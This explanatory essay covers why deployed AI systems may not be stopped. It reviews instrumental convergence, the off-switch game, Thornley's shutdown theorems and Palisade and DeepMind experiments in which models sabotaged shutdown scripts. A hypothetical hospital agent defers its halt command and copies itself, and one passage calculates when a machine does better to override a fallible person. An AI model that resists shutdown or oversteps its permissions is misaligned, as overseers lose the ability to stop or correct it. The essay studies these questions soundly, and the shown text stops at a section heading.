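# Goal-directed resistance and dependence-driven persistence: two reasons a deployed AI system may not be stopped

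## What are the two reasons a deployed AI system might keep running when it should stop?

People who run an artificial intelligence (AI) system may have good reason to stop it if it makes harmful mistakes, an intruder takes it over, or it behaves in ways that nobody intended. Stopping it can mean pausing it, shutting it down, withdrawing it from users or replacing it. Worries about losing control of machines go back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, and much of the later literature concerns systems that act to undermine the people in charge of them. But a stop can also fail without any resistance from the system, because people have come to depend on it too much to stop it.

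The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that performs complex tasks adaptively, uses tools and interacts with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. It defines deployment as putting a system into operational use, where real users can reach it. Suppose a hospital deploys an agent to schedule nurses' shifts, allot beds and book operating theatres. The ward managers find that on some nights it leaves the cardiac ward without a nurse trained to work there. The chief executive wants to halt the agent until the supplier fixes the fault.

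In one version of the story, the agent keeps issuing schedules after it receives the halt command. Its goal is to keep the operating theatres as full as possible, which it can't do once halted. It has permission to edit its own settings, so it moves the halt command to the end of a queue and starts a second copy of itself on another server. The wards could manage well without it, because staff still draw up the weekend rota by hand and could do the whole week's by the evening.

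In the other version, nobody tells the agent to stop, although it would do so within a second. The hospital dismissed its schedulers two years ago and let the licence on the old software lapse, and nobody on the staff now knows how to match shifts to beds and theatre lists. The chief executive works out that stopping the agent would mean cancelling operations and diverting ambulances. She presses the supplier to fix the agent but leaves it running, and the cardiac ward is short-staffed again on Thursday.

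The first story shows *goal-directed resistance*, in which an AI system acts to prevent, delay or evade a stop because of what it is pursuing. The system only needs a goal that a halt would interrupt; it does not have to hate anyone or fear being switched off. Many different goals fit that description, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. The second shows *dependence-driven persistence*, in which a system keeps running, whatever it does itself, because people will not accept the losses and expense of stopping it, including those of switching to something else.

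An observer may find it hard to tell whether a system's failure to stop was goal-directed resistance. An ordinary software bug, for example, can put a halt command at the back of a queue. It therefore helps to have a separate term, *shutdown resistance*, for any interference with a stop that people observe in a model, whatever its cause. Some shutdown resistance is goal-directed, but not necessarily all of it.

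Dependence is not a failure in itself. A hospital that relies on a safe and useful scheduling agent is right to keep it running. Dependence becomes a problem when a hazard appears that would justify stopping the agent if the hospital had a decent substitute, and the hospital keeps it running because it has none. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies safety engineering methods to AI, lists among rival accounts one that treats loss of control as a harm in itself, alongside lost money and lost lives. On that account, a hospital that could not do without even a safe agent might already have come to harm. That seems too strong for a scheduling agent. The weaker claim that nobody knows in advance which systems will need stopping is much harder to deny. British government guidance, quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing for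 a January 2026 debate, likewise says that, irrespective of a system's safety, "it is vital to be able to intervene in its operations".

The chief executive in the second story may be right. If stopping the agent would hurt more patients in a week than the faulty rota hurts in a month, leaving it on is the better of two bad choices. In that case, the hospital made its mistake two years earlier, when it gave up every other way of doing the work. Dependence-driven persistence does not imply that anyone is being weak or foolish when they decide to keep the system running.

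### The four steps of a stop

A successful stop takes four steps.

1. Someone notices the hazard.
2. Someone with the authority to do so decides to stop the system.
3. A person or a mechanism carries out the stop.
4. People cope without the system.

Goal-directed resistance most obviously interferes with the third step, as it does in the hospital, but a more capable agent could interfere earlier. Bengio and colleagues list several capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception (which includes producing false beliefs about the system's own objectives and actions) and evasion of oversight (getting round monitoring or disabling it). An agent with those capabilities could keep the ward managers from ever noticing the fault. The list also includes persuasion, which the agent could use on the chief executive at the moment of decision, and autonomous replication, the ability to make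 and maintain copies, which would let one copy keep running after the hospital switched another off. In the simple case, resistance doesn't affect the fourth step, because the wards are fine once somebody does switch the agent off.

With dependence, the difficulty of the fourth step, living without the system, also prevents the second, deciding to stop it. The managers have noticed the fault, and the switch works, but the chief executive can foresee what the wards will look like without a rota and so never decides to stop the agent. If the order had gone out anyway, the agent would have halted at once. But ward staff would have been begging for it back by evening, and a stop is unlikely to last when people can't manage without the system.

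The hospital therefore learns little about one step by testing another. In a monthly drill, a technician might send the halt command and check that the agent stops for ten seconds. The hospital in the second story would pass every time. The hospital could instead run the wards by hand for a day, leaving the agent on but hiding its schedules from the staff. The hospital in the first story would pass this test without learning whether the agent will obey a halt command.

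Official planning has concentrated on the earlier steps. In July 2025, the research organisation RAND published a study for the British government on how to prepare for emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. The House of Lords Library groups RAND's main recommendations under threat detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. These correspond fairly well to noticing a problem, deciding to stop the system, and carrying out that decision. The Library's summary does not cover how people would continue their work once the system is off.

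### Where the distinction comes from

In 2023, officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked Oly Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI system that got too dangerous. In *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), Sourbut remarked that the reflex answer is the technical one about off switches, which is that a system will often do better at its task if it prevents its operator from shutting it down. He set that aside as a point about motives and instead described the mechanics, listing six properties that make a system harder to unplug.

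Two of the six, *rapidity* and *imperceptibility*, mean that nobody sees the danger in time. *Robustness* means that the system is hard to unplug, for instance because engineers have given it backups and no single point of failure. *Dependence* means that some or all of us benefit from keeping the system running despite the harms. *Defence* means that the system may act against people who try to unplug it. *Expansionism* covers replication, spread and growth, which help a system acquire the other five. A system does not need all six, because enough of any one will do.

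The list includes both dependence and defence, which closely resemble the two mechanisms in the hospital. It also shows that there are more than two reasons a system might not stop. A program with backups in three data centres, for example, can be very hard to switch off even if it pursues no goal and nobody needs it. This kind of robustness makes a system harder to stop under either mechanism, so people who want to keep a system stoppable have to deal with it in both cases.

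Sourbut borrowed the phrase "too big to fail" to explain dependence, which he said protects a system in two ways. The collateral damage from unplugging the system makes doing so less attractive to everyone. It also gives the people whose livelihoods or comforts are at stake an incentive to oppose the stop, which is why he asked who the "we" in the officials' question was. A single hospital has a chief executive, but a system that serves a whole country may have no one whose decision settles the matter. The second step can then fail even though most of those involved would prefer a stop.

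He also considered who would want each property. Developers have a clear commercial incentive to build in robustness, and much the same incentive to build in speed and dependence while they compete for market share. A system would have its own incentive to develop imperceptibility, defence and expansionism. He thought these were more likely to arrive later, with AI that has general ability and an awareness of its own situation. He predicted that dependence would cause problems first, with emotional attachment and misplaced concern for the welfare of AI systems mattering perhaps as much as money.

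A better-known version of the distinction appeared in the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science that governments agreed to at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. It divides loss of control into two kinds. In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed them to do this, or it may be unintended. In *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then fail to oversee them, either because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or because people trust the system so strongly that they stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. The report notes that passive loss of control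 has had particularly little study, and the rest of its chapter covers the active kind.

The 2026 edition goes further in that direction. Its chapter on loss of control covers only active scenarios and leaves passive ones to a footnote and a glossary entry. Bengio and colleagues now attribute passive loss of control to "over-reliance", in which AI is widely used and people rely on it too heavily to make their decisions or to keep other important parts of society working. The definition no longer mentions failed oversight. This brings it closer to dependence, since a society can rely on a system that it watches very closely.

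Still, "over-reliance" can mean trusting a system too much or needing it too much, and the footnote cites a chapter on human autonomy that covers both. In one experiment reported there, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. That is a failure to notice or to act on a visible error, and it would matter just as much if the system were easy to replace. Another study, which bears on how well people cope without the system, found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis.

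A third version of the hospital example shows how passive loss of control differs from dependence. The hospital has kept its schedulers and its old software, but nobody has checked the agent's rotas since Christmas because they have always been good. The cardiac ward is short of staff for months before anyone asks why. The first step fails because people have stopped overseeing the agent, yet the hospital could stop it tomorrow with almost no disruption. Regular audits would solve this problem, but they wouldn't help the hospital whose chief executive fully understands the fault report and still can't stop the agent because the hospital depends on it. Passive loss of control can lead to dependence, since staff who no longer check the rotas may eventually forget how to make them.

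### What counts as "loss of control"

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether the second hospital has lost control of anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) counts dependence on a large enough scale as a loss of control, alongside the deliberate release of a dangerous agent and runaway automated AI research. It describes an economy so entangled with AI that "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive", and compares this to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The paper argues from competitive pressure and this analogy, so its claim is more a forecast than a report of something that has happened.

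Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use a much narrower definition, in which loss of control occurs when a system's developers can no longer reliably predict or steer its behaviour. They leave out passive scenarios and study systems that seek power, arguing that a system which actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one which merely behaves unpredictably. That is a fair reason for setting priorities, but it doesn't show that dependence is easy to recover from, because a system on which people depend may be entirely predictable. The definition also takes the developer's point of view, so it doesn't cover the second story, in which the supplier can steer the agent but the customer is stuck.

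A scheme by Stix and colleagues, which Uuk and colleagues summarise, classifies cases by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how difficult the consequences are to interrupt), rather than by cause. A case low on both is a deviation, one with high severity but low persistence is bounded loss of control, and one high on both is strict loss of control. Resistance and dependence could each produce a persistent case, and the scheme would give the two the same label. It is therefore more useful to officials for judging how bad a situation is than for deciding what to do about it.

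The two editions of the international report do not settle the matter either. The 2025 edition describes a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition keeps that phrase in its glossary, but its main text describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". Even the newer wording does not clearly cover dependence, because the systems must first be outside anyone's control, and both editions count the ability to halt a system as part of controlling it. The second hospital can halt its system. Whether it has lost control therefore depends on whether people still have an ability that they cannot use without unacceptable harm.

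Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, would probably say that the difference between the two reasons hardly matters. They argue that even people who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control, and they propose defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Similarly, a hospital has lost some control over what it cares about if it cannot staff its wards safely with or without its AI agent, even if the agent obeys every command. No AI system has to gain control for this to happen. The definition is attractive and fits dependence-driven persistence better than the other definitions do, but it is very broad. Chin and colleagues note that loss of control in this sense has long been possible and needs nothing close to superintelligence. A regulator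 who adopted the definition would find loss of control nearly everywhere, and would still need another way to identify systems that resist being stopped.

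## Why might an AI system's goals lead it to resist being stopped?

An AI system may resist being stopped because it can't finish its job once it is switched off. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent it. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he imagined a robot built to win chess games, whose makers reassure onlookers that they can unplug it. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so a robot that chooses well will try to stop them from unplugging it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that very smart adults kept disputing this argument, even though his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends.

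Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended the argument to almost any goal and named the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi will usually get further if it continues to exist. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns, for example, to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their other plans, not because they have a drive to do so.

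It is easy to run three claims together here:

- A stop would hinder the system's goal.
- The system prefers, all things considered, to avoid the stop.
- The system acts on that preference.

Bostrom states the thesis in one sentence that goes from the first item in this list to the last. He observes that certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, and concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Each step needs more support than that sentence provides.

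Stopping an agent hinders its goal only if the goal extends into the future and the agent could do something for it later. The effect also depends on what happens after the stop. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself or move to another machine, so the survival of one copy may matter less than whether anything still pursues the goal. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent aims to keep the operating theatres full. Stopping it doesn't hinder that goal if the supplier will replace it with a version that fills them equally well, but hinders it considerably if the new version will leave theatres empty whenever the cardiac ward is short of nurses. Such an agent might accept routine maintenance and resist only a correction, which is when the hospital most needs it to stop.

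A system can have no preference against being stopped, even when stopping would plainly hurt its goal. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, can't win a game that somebody cuts short. But Thornley (2024) observes in *The shutdown problem* that MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people can shut it down, so whatever it may want makes no difference to whether it resists. A system may also have other goals that give it reason to stop.

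Finally, a system that prefers to stay on needs a way to resist being stopped, and resisting has to be worth the time and computing power that the system could have used for its task. Thornley's examples of resistance include disabling the off-switch, making promises or threats, copying itself to new servers and blocking access to its power source.

### The off-switch game

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues treated this worry as a design problem. They called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. They looked for a way to adjust an agent's goal so that it would accept a shutdown and otherwise behave as before. The best they could do was make it indifferent between disabling its off-switch and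 switching itself off. This is a weak basis for safety because an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a positive reason for a machine to let a person switch it off. Their machine is trying to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It moves first, and can either act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also defer, which means announcing its plan and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off-switch.

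Suppose the hospital's agent is of this kind and plans to move a nurse off the cardiac ward so that two theatres can open on Saturday. It gives the plan a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the hospital and a 10% chance of being worth −20 (the numbers are invented).

| The machine's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | nothing gained or lost | 0 |
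| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a person who errs 30% of the time | 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 | 5.7 |

A perfect judge blocks the plan only when it would do harm, so deferring gains the machine 2 points over acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a machine facing a perfectly rational person never does worse by deferring, and does strictly better whenever it believes its plan could either help or do harm. The person's decision gives the machine information about whether the plan is good.

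The result changes when the ward manager makes mistakes. A manager who errs 30% of the time stops a harmful plan seven times in ten, which gains the machine 1.4 points, but also vetoes a good plan three times in ten, which loses it 2.7. Deferring therefore scores 1.3 points lower than acting, so the machine does better to bypass the manager. Every point in the calculation is a benefit or harm to the hospital, so the machine isn't being selfish.

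With these numbers, the machine defers only if it expects the manager to err less than about 18% of the time. Most of the loss from the manager's errors comes from vetoes of good plans. Even if the manager caught every harmful plan, the machine would not defer if it expected 30% of its good plans to be vetoed, since that lowers the value of deferring to 6.3. If the machine puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%, it defers only if it expects an error rate below about 2%. All of these probabilities are the machine's own estimates, so a machine that overrates its plans will behave just like one that has good reason to trust them.

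Sometimes a machine ought to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't let the child switch it off. The danger is that an overconfident machine would also override the hospital's chief executive. Their model of human error is more favorable to people than a flat 30% error rate, because it assumes people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Even under that model, a machine that is sure enough of its plan stops deferring to people.

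Later work has generalised the game without removing this problem. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out what the machine will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that its choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a step in which the person communicates preferences and the machine uses them to estimate what the person values. When the person is fallible, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty isn't sufficient. The hospital's machine was uncertain about its plan and still did better by acting.

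A designer could make the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the machine less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more options. They also point out that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information in their model. With other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide whether to go ahead. An agent that can read the hospital's records would often have such sources.

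### What Thornley's theorems assume and prove

In the off-switch game, the machine is trying to serve the person. The philosopher Thornley drops that assumption and considers any agent that makes reasonably sensible choices. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues had proved related results for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning the probability-weighted value of the outcomes, and Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents.

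One theorem connects preference to action. It concerns situations in which the agent can affect only the chance that someone presses the button: it can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are consistent, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
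- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a better chance of getting what it prefers.
- It doesn't mind shifting probability between prospects that it ranks equally.
- It doesn't care about the act of tampering with the button, only about what results.

An agent like this that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The agent gives up nothing by tampering in this setting, so even a slight preference is enough. An agent that causes its own shutdown still takes the decision away from the people in charge, although it isn't resisting a stop.

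Another of Thornley's theorems concerns how often an agent will have such a preference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer when two runs are the same length. It could find anywhere from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one. If it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about how long it runs. An agent needs many preferences between runs of the same length to be useful, so a useful agent will often care whether someone presses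 the button.

Thornley's remaining theorem shows that an agent with complete and consistent preferences and some patience will, in some cases, make sacrifices to prevent or cause a later shutdown, so the resources that tampering with the button uses up won't always deter it. Suppose the fact-finder is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today, and that running for a day without finding anything is worth nothing to it. Then it would rather find no facts today and 101 tomorrow than find 50 today and shut down tonight. It will give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent the shutdown, and can use the resources that would have gone into finding them. A more patient agent would give up more. Removing this patience would make an agent less useful. A hospital, for example, would have little use for a scheduling agent that couldn't accept an empty operating theatre today for the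 sake of a full week.

Thornley doesn't conclude that safe agents are impossible. An agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions, so engineers can look for a safe design by considering which to drop. He is most interested in dropping completeness. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains that people want an agent that works to improve its results while the button is unpressed, but won't use any resources to move between the pressed and unpressed outcomes. Indifference can't produce this behavior, because an agent that was indifferent between shutting down and either a poor result or a good one would also have to be indifferent between the poor and good results. Instead, the agent must neither prefer one of the pressed and unpressed outcomes nor treat them as equal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean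 Utilities* (2025) connects this idea to the off-switch game by treating shutdown as a special case of a broader game in which a machine assists a person. One of its conditions is that an agent's preferences about its work should not depend on its preferences about shutdown, or the reverse.

An agent with gaps in its preferences could plan to have the shutdown button pressed in some cases where its results would be poor and prevent the press in others where they would be good. The overall chance of a shutdown would stay the same and the agent's results would improve, but people would no longer be choosing when to stop it. Thornley replied in the comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that resistance uses up resources, and that an agent trained never to spend resources to change when it shuts down would have no reason to start resisting. That is plausible if the training works,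 but so far researchers have only trained small agents in similar ways.

### Does the argument apply to real systems?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument from instrumental convergence ignores most of what an agent may care about. Staying on may help with one of its goals, but the agent may also aim to respect human preferences, and a request to stop is directly relevant to that aim. Nobody can predict whether the agent will resist without knowing all its goals and how much weight each carries.

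Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. He thinks Thornley's theorem on action describes only what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, so it should change what the agent believes. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also no longer be indifferent to tampering, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

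The off-switch game also shows that a machine may treat a request to stop as evidence and still not comply, because it gives the request only as much weight as it trusts the judgement of the person making it. The hospital's machine counted the manager's judgement as evidence and still did better by ignoring it. An agent that respected people's wishes for their own sake would not reason like this, but someone would have to build one. Thornley doubts that trainers could be confident of instilling even a narrower aversion to tampering. If they penalise an agent for blocking the button, it might learn to avoid only the methods they tested, and later build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad answers that engineers would need to train in this particular aversion only if agents were otherwise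 inclined to ignore urgent warnings. He gives his dog as an example of an agent that sometimes disobeys him without being a serious danger to him.

Thorstad is arguing about cases where continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. His objection is strong there, because a catastrophe would hinder a great many goals, and an agent would have to care very little about people to continue anyway. It is weaker in the hospital case, where an agent could care a good deal about the staff's wishes and still keep a faulty rota running because it thinks the managers have misread the figures.

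It can also be hard to say what counts as tampering. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagined an AI system whose goal is to make money for its owner. The system influences the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such a system. The stipend makes the owner money, as intended, but also gives the owner a reason never to press the shutdown button. If the stipend counts as a bribe, a system can resist being stopped by making people depend on it.

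Developers could try to avoid the problem by making obedience the system's goal. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem*, an online version of Thornley's paper, expects them to build systems that follow instructions, including the instruction to shut down. That would help, provided that an instruction to stop takes priority over the earlier instruction to fill the theatres, and that the agent has no reason to avoid hearing the instruction to stop.

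Some researchers argue that training would tend to produce goals that favour staying on, whatever the trainers intend. Thorstad discusses a 2023 model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, in which an agent meets a situation outside its training. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have made it perform perfectly in training. Swapping two of the rewards in a function that favours shutting down gives an equally likely function that favours staying on. If the agent has enough other places to go, the functions that favour shutdown are a tiny minority. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across an albino snake. He seems to be right, so we can learn little about which goals training produces by counting the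 possible ones.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that the thesis holds only partly, even when an agent's desires are chosen at random. The biases he derives include one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving the agent's existing desires. The second bias supports the corresponding part of Bostrom's argument and fits the scheduling agent that accepts maintenance but resists correction.

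A more basic doubt is whether trained models maximise a goal at all. Thorstad cites work by Adam Bales that challenges this way of representing AI agents. If a model is closer to a collection of habits triggered by different situations, the chess argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to it. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and come to represent them as utility functions, but that is a prediction about more advanced systems. Thornley's reply is better because his theorem on action doesn't require a maximiser, only an agent that meets the six assumptions, and he allows that "wanting" something may mean no more than acting as if one wants it. A model could meet those conditions throughout a long task even if it has no lasting goal between tasks, though only experiments can show whether current models do.

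### When training rewards the means

In the explanation so far, staying on is a means for the AI system to achieve another goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe a different route, in which training turns a means into a goal in itself.

Developers often can't write down what they want from an agent, so they ask people to choose between short stretches of behaviour. They fit a reward function to these choices and train the agent to maximize it. But people often choose something for what it will lead to. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when she would have been happier with a healthier ice cream.

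The usual method of fitting the reward rests on the same mistaken assumption as the assistant's, that people judge a stretch of behaviour only by what happens in it. They also judge it by where it is heading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps this way when comparing them, and the comparisons link all the situations the agent can be in, the fitted reward for a situation will match its expected long-run value instead of its immediate value. The agent then earns reward for being on the way to the goal.

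They use a three-state example to show how badly an agent can do when its fitted reward is wrong. The agent starts in a waiting state worth 0, passes through a stepping stone worth −1, and reaches a goal worth a large amount, say 100, before returning to the waiting state. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average, an agent that keeps repeating this cycle earns about 0.97 points per step. If the fitted reward wrongly gives the stepping stone 5 points, the cycle appears to earn about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone appears to earn 5. The agent therefore stays there permanently and loses 1 point per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

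Something similar happened in a 2018 study that Marklund and colleagues discuss. An agent with a learned reward played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Being there had earned it reward, and finishing the level would have ended the game.

Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down, and the fitted reward gives it some credit for each step towards doing so. The agent may then stay on to keep taking those steps. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, although strictly the steps earn the reward, and staying on is a way to take more of them. The same flaw might lead a reward fitted to people's choices to credit a scheduling agent simply for being on, because people value a running agent for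 the rotas it will produce. Such an agent would have reason to resist being stopped even after finishing its work, or when a replacement would do the work equally well. The chess argument predicts no resistance in those cases.

The evidence for this route is limited. Marklund and colleagues' shutdown case is a thought experiment, and their proof that a slight mix-up leads to the worst result covers only the three-state example. They also expect their definition of the mix-up to be too strict for real settings.

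They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists usually ask these patients to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first, then for longer and longer. A reward fitted to therapists' choices might give credit for each short success, and a cured patient would provide no more of these successes. The system could therefore keep asking for one minute at a time, so that the patient never recovers or stops needing it.

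## What have shutdown experiments on AI models found?

Researchers usually test for shutdown resistance by interrupting a language model during a task and telling it to stop. Some models have interfered with the shutdown mechanism, but how often they do so depends heavily on the wording of their instructions.

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots and most current agents. The model is given a series of easy maths problems, which it requests one at a time. Partway through, it receives a notice that its next request will trigger a script that shuts down its machine. A compliant model makes the request anyway and never finishes the series. The researchers counted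 only successful attempts to get round the shutdown as resistance.

Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that the shutdown was more than an interruption. When the researchers added an instruction to the user's message telling the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave the shutdown priority over any other instruction.

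Models obeyed less when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer supplies before any user's message. Schlatter and colleagues did not expect this. The highest rate of resistance they report for any model explicitly told not to interfere is 97%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributes that figure to Grok 4, which had resisted 93% of the time before the researchers made the wording stricter. The 97% probably comes from trials that used the system prompt, since it is otherwise hard to reconcile with the 2%. Lower obedience to the system prompt is awkward for operators, because a supplier would naturally put a hospital agent's rule about halting there.

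The group later repeated the experiment with a robot dog. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model uses the dog's camera to steer it around a room on patrol. A person presses a large red button that will shut the dog down at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw the button press and acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the robot's code. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation. Ten physical trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the behaviour isn't confined to maths problems.

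### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind built their own version of the maths task and read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* concludes that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. Its instructions were to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from solving them, and they didn't make clear which took priority. The team then varied the instructions.

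| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of 1,000 runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Shut down now that you have finished the task | 100% |

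Gemini's 7% covers only the runs in which it complied immediately. The team counted all other runs as failures, but in many of them the model just tried to save its results or submit its answers early, rather than sabotage the shutdown. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all of their 500 runs, including when they expected to be wiped and replaced.

A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, repeated part of this with Palisade's code. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% that Palisade had reported. With DeepMind's clarified wording, it resisted in none of 100 runs. This is a clear drop, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

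Palisade's researchers list ambiguity as a possible cause, but Live Science reported them as saying that such explanations "can't be the whole explanation". Some resistance remained after they clarified their prompts. DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's. One difference is that DeepMind also told the model how to comply, after noticing that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. This confusion would lower DeepMind's strict compliance rate, but it explains less of Palisade's remaining resistance, since Palisade counted only models that had got round the shutdown.

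Readers of DeepMind's post disagreed about how ambiguous the original wording was. One commenter compared it to telling someone to do a maths quiz and to let go of the pen if anybody comes to take it. Few people would respond by hiding the pen. A member of the team answered that the model's situation was more like an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to get the key without ending the game, and Gemini's written reasoning was often similar.

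DeepMind's results count against a survival drive. A model that valued its own continuation should have resisted most when it expected to be wiped, but these models didn't resist at all. None of the three models resisted after finishing its work (last row of the table), which also counts against the worry that training has turned staying on into a goal in itself.

But goal-directed resistance doesn't require a survival drive. A model that interferes with a shutdown to finish its maths problems has a goal that the shutdown would interrupt. Ambiguous instructions explain why the model put the task first, but it still interfered because of the task. Another commenter similarly objected that the models may have recognised that a shutdown would hinder their task, and simply given more weight to a clear instruction when they had one.

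The DeepMind team replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model only pursues the task given in the current session, its operator can write a rule that accepting a shutdown always comes first, and the model will probably follow it. A goal that training had built into the model would be much harder to override. The commenter doubted that operators could write a rule for every unwanted means to an end, and expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this sort of reasoning. The DeepMind team did not claim that its wording would work in other settings. It classed the result as evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions, not of models with their own agenda. That seems right for these models, though a hospital with an agent that won't halt faces the same immediate problem in either case.

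### Blackmail and the protection of other models

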